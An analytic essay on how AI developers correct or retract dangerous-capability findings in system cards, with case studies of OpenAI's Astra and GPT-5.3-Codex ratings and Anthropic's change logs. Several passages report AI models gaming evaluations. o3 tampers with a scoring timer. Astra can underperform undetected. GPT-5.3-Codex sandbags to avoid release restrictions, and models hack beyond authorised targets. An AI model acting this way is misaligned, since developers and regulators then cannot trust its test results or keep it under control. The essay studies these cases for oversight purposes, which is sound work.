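# When AI developers retract their own safety findings as mistakes

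## How developers report dangerous capabilities, and how a report can be withdrawn

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network, and publish the results. Occasionally a company retracts one of its safety findings, announcing that the finding was wrong and that people should no longer rely on it. A finding of danger can oblige a company to hold back a model, limit who may use it and pay for extra monitoring, and a retraction can lift those obligations. The company retracting a finding is usually the same one that ran the test, judged the result and faced the obligations, so regulators, boards and the public have to decide how far to believe the retraction.

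A developer's obligations come from its safety framework, a published policy that lists the capabilities the developer considers dangerous and the steps it will take when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for catastrophic risk, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, and California law now requires large developers to publish one that includes thresholds.

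### From a test score to a determination

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how test results lead to decisions. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical, defined in words. A model is High in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. Measuring this directly would mean helping novices make weapons, so OpenAI uses indirect tests, such as questions about failed laboratory procedures. For each automated test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests a model may have reached the capability threshold.

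Before a release, staff run these tests and compile the scores, with any doubts about them, into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence, for example from outside evaluators or laboratory studies. The indicative scores inform the committee's conclusion but do not settle it, because OpenAI also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The outcome is a threshold determination, the developer's formal judgement of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

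When OpenAI announced the framework, it said the committee's guidance goes to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision on a release. "Leadership" here means the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership also appoints the committee's members and can decide without them. A safety committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI then publishes its safety tests and its reasons for releasing the model in a system card, a document that accompanies the model.

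The models o3 and o4-mini were the first to go through this version of the process, in April 2025. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports mixed biology results. Every version of the two models scored below the experts' consensus mark of 54% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but all of them beat the human average of 40% on a set of virology questions. OpenAI wrote that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In cybersecurity, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking puzzles when given twelve attempts at each, but neither model could complete a simulated network attack until testers gave it part of the solution in code. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached High in any of the three areas, though another committee might have concluded from the same biology scores that they did. Because of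 the group's decision, OpenAI did not have to write a formal report on safeguards, but it added some protections anyway.

Under the framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

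### Why a finding can be wrong in either direction

A test can understate what a model can do if the testers fail to draw it out, which is called weak elicitation. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing versions that do not refuse dangerous requests and giving them the best available tools, but it still treats any single result as a lower bound. In the o3 tests, o4-mini did poorly on one group of software tasks because it did not follow the required answer format, and OpenAI thought more work by testers might raise the score. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could do badly on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

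Faulty grading can raise or lower a score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten popular tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, and found that seven had flaws in how they judged success. Such flaws, along with flaws in task design, can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in a test called τ-bench, while broken checks in the web-browser section of another test, OSWorld, understated performance by 28%. Models can also corrupt the grading. When METR tested o3 before its release, it caught the model tampering with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts at one task, for instance by altering the timer so that its code appeared implausibly fast. METR scored these attempts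 as zero, but a tester who missed the tampering would have recorded them as highly successful.

A test is contaminated if the model has already seen the answers or can look them up. This usually inflates the score, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company worried about contamination and built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also far outperformed its predecessor on the new test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A good reason to distrust a test is therefore a reason to test again, but not enough to conclude that the result is false. The replacement test may also need checking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) abandons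 a contaminated programming test and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it for flaws too.

Once models get perfect scores on a test, it also can no longer be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, a problem called saturation. By 2025, OpenAI's models were close to perfect on coding questions from its own job interviews, which take about an hour, but these results did not show how well the models would handle research lasting months.

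Experts can also reasonably disagree about when help to a novice becomes "meaningful", and even about how to mark a single answer. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an automated grader that looked for factual errors agreed with human checkers 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it mostly sided with the grader. OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it met the definition. This is a precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the developer cannot rule that out.

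### Five ways to take a finding back

With so many places for a fault to lie, retractions differ in what the developer says went wrong. Suppose an invented developer gives its model 100 questions on laboratory work, with the line at 60. The model gets 64 right, and the developer announces that it has crossed the threshold. Some months later the developer could withdraw or weaken that finding in any of these ways:

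- Correcting a number: "We counted ten answers twice, and the model got 54 right."
- Blaming a faulty test: "Many of the questions were on a public website with their answers, so the 64 tells us little about skill."
- Rereading the rule: "Our framework concerns help to novices. This test measured help to trained biologists, so it never bore on the threshold."
- Moving the threshold: "We put the line at 60 because we thought novices scored 30. They score 55, so the line belongs at 75."
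- Revising an overall risk rating: "The model did cross the line, but we misjudged how hard the materials are to get, and we now rate the risk of a catastrophe as very low instead of low."

Outsiders can check some of these reasons for withdrawing a report far more easily than others. Anyone with the answer sheets can recount them. Checking a claim that questions leaked requires access to the questions and, ideally, a second test. Outsiders can compare a new reading of the rule with the wording the developer published before it knew the score. The last two reasons depend on arguments about novices, materials and attackers, which give the developer the most room to reach the answer it prefers.

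All five rest on a claim that the developer got something wrong, whereas a developer can change its policy without claiming an error. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, although Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that its recent models had already risen to "medium" risk in that category. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and proposed to handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It did not correct the earlier medium ratings. OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, even if none of OpenAI's own test results were wrong. It would have to say so publicly, and the overall risk could not meaningfully increase.

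Correcting a mistake is hardest to distinguish from changing a policy when a developer moves a threshold. If the developer says it misjudged where the danger begins, it is making a factual claim that evidence can support or undermine. If it says it now prefers a different threshold, it is announcing a policy, and the earlier finding remains true by the old standard. In both cases, a public reader may see only that a model once over the threshold no longer is.

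### Genuine error and motivated revision

A genuine error is a fault in the original finding that would be a fault whatever the result. For example, counting ten answers twice is a mistake whether the total comes out high or low. A motivated revision is a change to a finding that the developer would not have made, or not on that evidence, if the finding had been convenient. A retraction can correct a genuine error and still be a motivated revision, because the first term describes the finding and the second describes the decision to change it.

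Suppose the invented developer decides by the average of two tests, again with the line at 60. Marked correctly, the model would score 61 on each. Marking errors raise the first score to 67 and lower the second to 55. The average is still 61, and the developer correctly announces that the model is over the line. The announcement threatens a product launch. Staff recheck the first test because its score looks suspiciously high, find the errors and correct it to 61. Nobody rechecks the second. The average is now 58, and the developer withdraws its correct finding.

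Every error the staff found was real, and an auditor who looked only at the correction would approve it. But the staff would not have looked for errors if the average had originally been 58, so the revision was motivated too, and it replaced a true determination with a false one. The problem is selective checking, which means looking for errors only in results one dislikes. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, and the staff may sincerely believe that they were being careful. Judging a retraction therefore requires knowing both whether the error existed and what the developer would have done with a welcome result, which a single case rarely reveals.

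The direction of a revision therefore matters. A revision may lower the stated risk, as in the invented example, or raise it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, after more tests and expert assessments, it said that Astra met the Critical threshold. This was an upward revision but not a retraction, because the August statement had left the question open. It was also inconvenient for OpenAI in the short term, as the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

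Upward and downward revisions also call for different explanations. If every test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, stated risk should tend to rise as testers get better at drawing out its capabilities, so an upward revision may not mean that anyone made a mistake. For a downward revision, the developer has to explain why the model looked more capable than it was, whether because of leaked answers, lenient grading, tampering or a misjudgement by the experts. The consequences of error differ too. An unwarranted High or Critical rating can slow legitimate work, and OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt people defending computer systems. An unwarranted downgrade can leave a dangerous capability in public use without the safeguards the developer had promised for it.

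## Corrections printed in system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI both edit their system cards after publication and keep a dated change log at the front of each document. Most entries correct spelling, chart labels or scores that were off by a fraction of a percentage point, and few bear on whether a model was safe to release. They still show how each company handles mistakes that are easy to admit, and a company that is vague about those is unlikely to be clearer about more damaging ones.

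### Wrong numbers and missed cheating

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, gave wrong results for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. The test is part of Anthropic's work on reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a passing grade, and it uses coding tasks that have no honest solution. Anthropic published the correct results on 5 August in an addendum for its next model, Opus 4.1, but left the wrong ones in the original card until 2 September. The change log calls the old results "incorrect" and refers readers to the addendum and a footnote, but it gives neither the old figures nor the new ones.

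This error did not affect the most consequential decision in the card, which was to release Opus 4 with stricter protections. Anthropic did so because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold for weapons development, and it based that judgement mainly on biology tests and outside experts' reports.

Anthropic was more exact in the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which lists corrected scores beside the old ones. The company had improved its method for detecting cheating, and the new method caught answers that the old one had missed. It flagged three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. It also flagged three on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts online, and the best score for a single agent fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

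Anthropic marked those three BrowseComp answers wrong without re-running the questions. In the multi-agent version of the test, it found 11 suspect answers, blocked the leaks and re-ran the problems, and the agents still solved 8 of the 11. The single agent might also have solved some of its three questions on a second try, so marking them all wrong probably lowered its score slightly.

A search for cheating can only lower a score, since it never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Anthropic also re-verified only its best single-agent result. Both choices work against a company when it uses the benchmark to advertise its model. But on a test of dangerous capabilities, the same search would make the model look less dangerous, so a developer could check selectively. Outsiders therefore need to know which tests a developer applied a new detection method to, and when.

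### One commitment in three wordings

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic also changed a sentence in the Opus 4.6 card that described one of its promises. The promise arose from a difficulty with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version then in force, once a model crossed a certain threshold for AI research, Anthropic had to set out the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores Anthropic had been using to show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below it, relying mainly on staff impressions of the model and an employee survey.

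Anthropic had seen this coming. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage risk reports for later models, so that its compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what they could do. These reports examine the danger that a model will work against the people relying on it. Anthropic has since described which models the promise covers in three ways:

- "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", in the Opus 4.6 card as first published;
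- "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", in the same card from 10 February;
- "all future frontier models clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", in an entry of the same date on the page that Anthropic (2023) keeps for its policy.

Each added word can exempt a model from the reporting requirement. A small, cheap model released in 2027 might outperform Opus 4.5 while being far from the frontier of its day. It would need a report under the first wording, but arguably not under the second. A new flagship that narrowly beat Opus 4.5 would need a report under the second wording, but Anthropic could argue that the third did not cover it. Both "frontier" and "clearly" also require the kind of judgement that Anthropic had made the promise in order to avoid.

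Anthropic said it added "frontier" to "accurately mirror" the wording of the commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. By that account, the company had misquoted its own promise too broadly and corrected the mistake within days. The policy page also has "frontier", which fits this explanation. The edit gave Anthropic no advantage with Opus 4.6, because the model counted under all three wordings and the company published a sabotage report on it the same day. The edit would be a narrowing only if "frontier" were missing from the Opus 4.5 card, and that card is public, so a false explanation would be easy to detect.

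The word "clearly" has no such explanation. The two wordings dated 10 February cannot both be exact. The one on the policy page is not in quotation marks, so it may be a loose paraphrase, but it still narrows the promise for anyone who relies on that page. The difference soon mattered less, because Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February. The new version requires it to publish a risk analysis of any model "significantly more capable" than those it has already covered, which leaves at least as much room for judgement as "clearly exceeding". But Anthropic presented that change as a rewrite and did not claim to be fixing an error.

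### Corrections to the Mythos Preview and Fable 5 cards

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners, on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. It removed a quotation from a chapter of staff impressions because the words came from Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed whether the model might have interests that matter morally. Anthropic wrote that the new text reflected "the most recent version of their report". Anthropic may have misread the report, or Eleos may have revised it after Anthropic wrote its summary. In the correction, Anthropic did not specify which, or list the findings that changed. Eleos has the original report and could object if Anthropic's summary were still wrong, which nobody outside the company can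 easily do for an in-house test.

The same card contained what looks like a worse error. A reader noticed that a chart labelled "dishonesty rate" gave Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model, the highest score of the models shown, at 80.0%. The label implied that it was the most dishonest of them, but the title and surrounding text suggested the opposite, and the reader suspected that the chart really showed honesty. A nearby chart of hallucinations seemed to have the same fault. The reader had also asked Opus 4.6 to look for problems in the card's charts, and it flagged the dishonesty chart first. Anthropic's log for 8 April mentions neither chart, and no public answer from the company is known.

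If the reader was right, the labelling error made Anthropic look worse than its data did, which is some evidence that it was careless rather than deliberate. The error also shows that whether a correction favours the developer is, alone, a poor guide to whether the correction is justified. Relabelling the chart would make an alarming result reassuring, but it would still be correct, and anyone with the underlying scores could quickly confirm it.

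Anthropic also wrote in the card that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation process, which had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. A change log would not have shown these oversights because Anthropic caught them before publication. Change logs therefore undercount a developer's mistakes, especially when its internal checking is best.

The Fable 5 card is a different case because Anthropic rewrote it to match a change in the model's safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. One of these detects requests that would speed up the development of frontier language models, such as help with building the systems that train them. In June 2026 Anthropic reversed its approach to this safeguard and changed how it behaved. According to Anthropic (2026), Fable 5 now passes such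 requests to an older Opus model, and Anthropic's own apps show the user which model answered.

The original account was accurate when Anthropic wrote it, so the rewriting did not correct an error. Anthropic explained in the log entry of 11 June that an earlier version of the card described the initial safeguards. It kept some of the old material in the chapter on model welfare and labelled it as referring to the earlier version, but deleted a footnote about how models behaved under the old safeguard, calling it "no longer relevant". The footnote is no longer relevant to a customer, but a regulator asking whether the model was safe on the day of its release would want it, and would need an archived copy of the card to get it. The same log lists fixes to spelling and to mislabelled figures, so a hurried reader could easily mistake a change of policy for another minor correction.

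### OpenAI's change logs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September and had six change-log entries by the end of the month. OpenAI admits a wrong result in only one of them. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of the quality and safety of health advice, "to correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". On the version of the test meant for clinicians, Astra now scores 64.7 when adjusted for answer length, compared with 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

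The entry does not give the old scores or explain what was misconfigured, so readers cannot tell whether the correction made Astra look better or worse. The older models' scores match those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, so OpenAI appears to have changed only Astra's scores. That was right if the fault affected only Astra's run, which seems likely because the older scores were published before Astra was tested.

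Another change weakened a claim without altering a number. After its models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible hacking task and plants a tempting shortcut outside the area it has permission to attack. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had. OpenAI presented this as evidence that customers could delegate work to Astra with more confidence. On 9 September, it expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to stress that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card now explains that the planted-shortcut test covers two planted services in unusually difficult puzzles.

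This revision does not fit any of the five ways of retracting a finding, because OpenAI stood by the result and said only that readers should infer less from it. The revision was also unflattering, since it weakened a selling point less than a week after launch. A careless reader of the launch post could come away with more confidence in Astra than OpenAI was prepared to defend.

On the same day, OpenAI revised its section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of only doing the task. OpenAI added examples and a clearer definition, but it also removed a chart comparing models' results, saying this was "to reduce confusion". It did not say the chart was wrong. If the data were sound, a better caption would also have reduced the confusion, and readers could still have compared the models. OpenAI handled a later change better. When it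 updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix and added a note to the main text.

Some changes never appear in a change log. OpenAI warns in both cards that scores for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. This practice is reasonable because the products change, but if an older model's score differs between two cards, a reader cannot tell whether the model changed, the test changed or OpenAI corrected a mistake without disclosing it.

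### The altered launch scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also changed scores in Astra's launch post within hours of publishing it. Forlini (2026) used archived copies to trace the changes for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, took it down and republished it that afternoon with different numbers. It then changed some of them again.

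| Test | Model | First version | Republished version | By the evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (advanced mathematics) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (advanced mathematics) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
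| ExploitBench, OpenAI's internal version (hacking) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6% throughout, but changes to the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 moved Astra's lead from about 10 points to almost 20, and finally to about 15. Other changes were unfavorable to OpenAI. Sol's higher hacking score made Astra's improvement on its predecessor look smaller, and two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on the clinicians' version of HealthBench.

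OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", and that it had made fixes so that the numbers showed its best estimate of "available model performance". This explains only some of the changes. The drop in the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% is small in percentage points, but a customer would see that the rate had halved. A fall of almost ten points for a rival's model is too large for the stated noise, and scores for rivals usually come from published leaderboards, not from OpenAI's own tests. Sol's new hacking score contradicted the stated aim, because OpenAI later said that it reflected a level of reasoning that customers cannot buy. OpenAI also changed its account of why the post had come down. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but maintained that it was unrelated to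 the scores.

The researchers Forlini consulted disagreed about how suspicious this was. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark work at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because developers are often still settling the exact model version and test set-up in the days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out that a company can quickly re-run tests under different conditions and keep the best scores. They also complained that the system card had hardly any detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% and back is noise.

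The revisions went in different directions, and several numbers returned to their first values. This fits a hurried launch better than a plan to make Astra look better, though it does not rule out selective checking. As a remedy, Chen suggested that companies report what changed in the test when they revise a score. Anthropic did that in a few lines for the cheating checks on Opus 4.6.

Test conditions can also affect a score far more than any later edit. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, rose from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI gave to journalists to 99.99% in the published post. The Arc Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 99.9% when it gave Astra a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set.

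### No withdrawn threshold crossing

None of these changes withdrew a finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold. The corrections described here come from five system cards and one launch post by two developers, so another developer may have withdrawn such a finding, but no outright withdrawal is known as of early December 2026.

This is partly because developers often avoid making the finding in the first place. Anthropic called its protections for Opus 4 "precautionary" and "provisional", and wrote that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. A year later, it treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, but added that it was hard to be fully confident either way. If a developer later became surer of a model's limits, it could end such a precautionary classification without admitting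 error. The public would see that the safeguards had been relaxed but would have no correction to examine.

OpenAI has committed itself more firmly in its recent cards, including by rating GPT-6 Astra Critical. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November with its own change log, covers two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), quoting the card's determinations in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, a first for a model it had released to the public. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of the company, credited it for "admitting this rather than dodging". Because OpenAI stated these findings outright, it could not later lower these models' ratings without saying it had been wrong or changing the rule.

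## OpenAI's High cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, had reached the threshold. Within a week, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard that the rating required. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that the requirement did not apply. The dispute was over how to read the framework, and no test result changed. OpenAI had published the framework ten months earlier, so outsiders could compare both readings with the text.

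### A rating without a firm finding

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real attacks. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the card for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that the model was below High but that OpenAI expected other models to reach that level "in the near future".

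OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company tests for this. OpenAI's staff studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required the ability to find advanced exploits, to run an attack from start to finish, and to do so consistently. OpenAI has a test for each ability. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles, and it rose from 87% to 90% on a test of breaking into web applications. It improved much more on attacks against simulated networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios where its predecessor had completed 8. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's cut-offs on all three tests.

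OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones because they had less clutter and no defenders. The model also solved two scenarios in an unintended way, by exploiting a logging service that exposed secrets. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model solved one of the two as intended and failed the other.

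Some outside evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave it a set of multi-stage attacks to carry out under realistic constraints, and it completed none of them. On Irregular's simpler challenges, the general-purpose GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had not rated High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, although the testing set-up differed. The evidence was mixed enough that OpenAI could reasonably have rated GPT-5.3-Codex High or not, and it chose High, the more cautious rating.

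### The missing safeguard

The High rating obliged OpenAI to put safeguards in place. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored its conversations automatically, and asked people who often used its riskier hacking abilities to verify their identity. These measures protect against misuse by customers. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework also lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which apply to "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that the model acts against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. A model that is skilled at hacking and runs all day inside OpenAI's own systems is a particular worry because it might be able to disable the tools that monitor it.

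The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. It also alleged that OpenAI had broken a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It pointed to the system card, where it had written that it "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete a serious attack.

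The condition predates February, as the words "in conjunction with" were already in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. They appear in a column that describes two dangers from a High model. One is that attackers will use it to launch many more attacks. The other is that a model with long-range autonomy could get around the barriers and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control it. If the safeguards against misalignment exist only to address the second danger, a model without long-range autonomy does not need them. Another passage supports this reading, since in it OpenAI tells its staff to identify the plausible ways harm could occur and then choose safeguards for each.

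But the autonomy condition is missing from the column that lists the required safeguards. That column limits misuse safeguards to external deployment and misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so it was the obvious place to add an autonomy condition if OpenAI had wanted one. A separate table covers models with long-range autonomy and calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if they are High in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity requirement mostly repeats that entry. OpenAI could answer that the separate table lists only "potential" responses, and that the cybersecurity row makes one of them mandatory.

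An appendix to the framework largely settles the matter. It lists claims a developer can make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". To support that claim, OpenAI would need evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously" in the way the company fears. Autonomy does matter, as OpenAI argued, but under the appendix a developer must demonstrate its absence to meet the requirement, while OpenAI treated its absence as a reason the requirement didn't apply. The reading in OpenAI's February note reverses the burden of proof, so that a lack of good evidence about autonomy counts in the company's favour instead of against it.

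At least one reader understood the rule broadly before anyone had a stake in it. Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, his April 2025 review of the new framework, that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. This is modest evidence, because his remark concerns which category triggers the safeguards, not what else might be needed to trigger them. After the release, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said he did not find the text ambiguous. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's case, that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view. None of these people is neutral, and no neutral party has ruled on the question. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm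 or deny any investigation.

The text therefore supports the Midas Project's reading more than OpenAI's, but OpenAI may still be sincere. Companies do draft rules badly, and a drafting mistake would be a genuine error whichever model exposed it. OpenAI also disclosed the problem itself, in a document it knew its critics would read. The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI had expected a High model since at least November, and its framework has an amendment procedure in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company could have clarified the rule before it applied to any model. Instead, OpenAI reported the ambiguity in the same document that announced the first model to trigger the requirement, and resolved it in a way that removed an obligation.

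xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also reinterpreted its framework, though OpenAI could at least point to wording in its own. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher writes that a week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

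### What OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

Even on OpenAI's own reading, it needed to believe that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations" (tests of something related), and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. In the system card, OpenAI named one proxy, a test of computer tasks called TerminalBench, but did not give the model's score or explain what score would have worried it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had neither robust evaluations of long-range autonomy nor a settled threshold for it.

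Other results in the same card suggest that the model could work alone for long periods. OpenAI concluded from the tests on simulated networks that the model had "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, saw it make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours and find new results after processing at least 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

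OpenAI may still have been right. Its definition requires the model to complete an attack capable of severe harm without direction, and even to trick people into helping when the attack calls for it. That is much more than working for many hours on a task an expert has chosen. Irregular's tests support OpenAI too. The model often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to, and the testers had to tell it to continue. It also failed every attempt at Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which come closest to OpenAI's definition.

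Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage machine-learning work in a simulated setting. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo cautioned that such gains may weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. However, the tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage from a company that was watching. Apollo also found little covert deception, although the model sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests of its knowledge, and in some cases reasoned that this would help it avoid restrictions on its release.

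OpenAI's internal safeguards included five months of monitoring how its staff used its coding models. The company took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. But the monitoring reviewed the model's actions after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that the monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, which the framework requires as proof that safeguards work. If the Midas Project's reading was correct, OpenAI came close to admitting the violation by conceding this.

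OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the model in opposite ways. It could not tell whether the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that it did. It could not properly measure long-range autonomy either, but it assumed the model lacked that ability because it had no evidence of it. OpenAI was more prepared to treat the model as a hacking risk than as an autonomy risk, since it had spent months preparing protections against misuse but its monitoring of internal use was not ready. A company could defend the different treatment by arguing that outsiders were the more immediate danger, and OpenAI did say that misuse was the most pressing risk. But it did not explain why "we cannot rule it out" was the right standard for hacking and not for autonomy.

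### Precautionary ratings and how they end

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The framework describes this kind of precautionary classification as a general practice. The practice makes sense because tests of dangerous capabilities are better at ruling out a capability than at proving that a model has it, and a developer that waited for proof might release several dangerous models first.

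A precautionary rating is also easy to remove. Suppose OpenAI had built a more realistic hacking test in March 2026 and GPT-5.3-Codex had failed it badly. The company could have dropped the High rating and loosened the safeguards, and its February statement would have remained true, because it could not rule out the capability at that time. OpenAI did not specify in the card what evidence would end the rating, so outsiders would have had no published standard for contesting the removal.

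Developers should be allowed to lift such precautions without humiliation. If they had to confess to an error each time, they would have a reason not to take precautions at all. But a regulator may read a lifted precaution as a new finding of safety. That would be right if better tests had ruled the capability out, but the developer might only have grown more comfortable with the same evidence.

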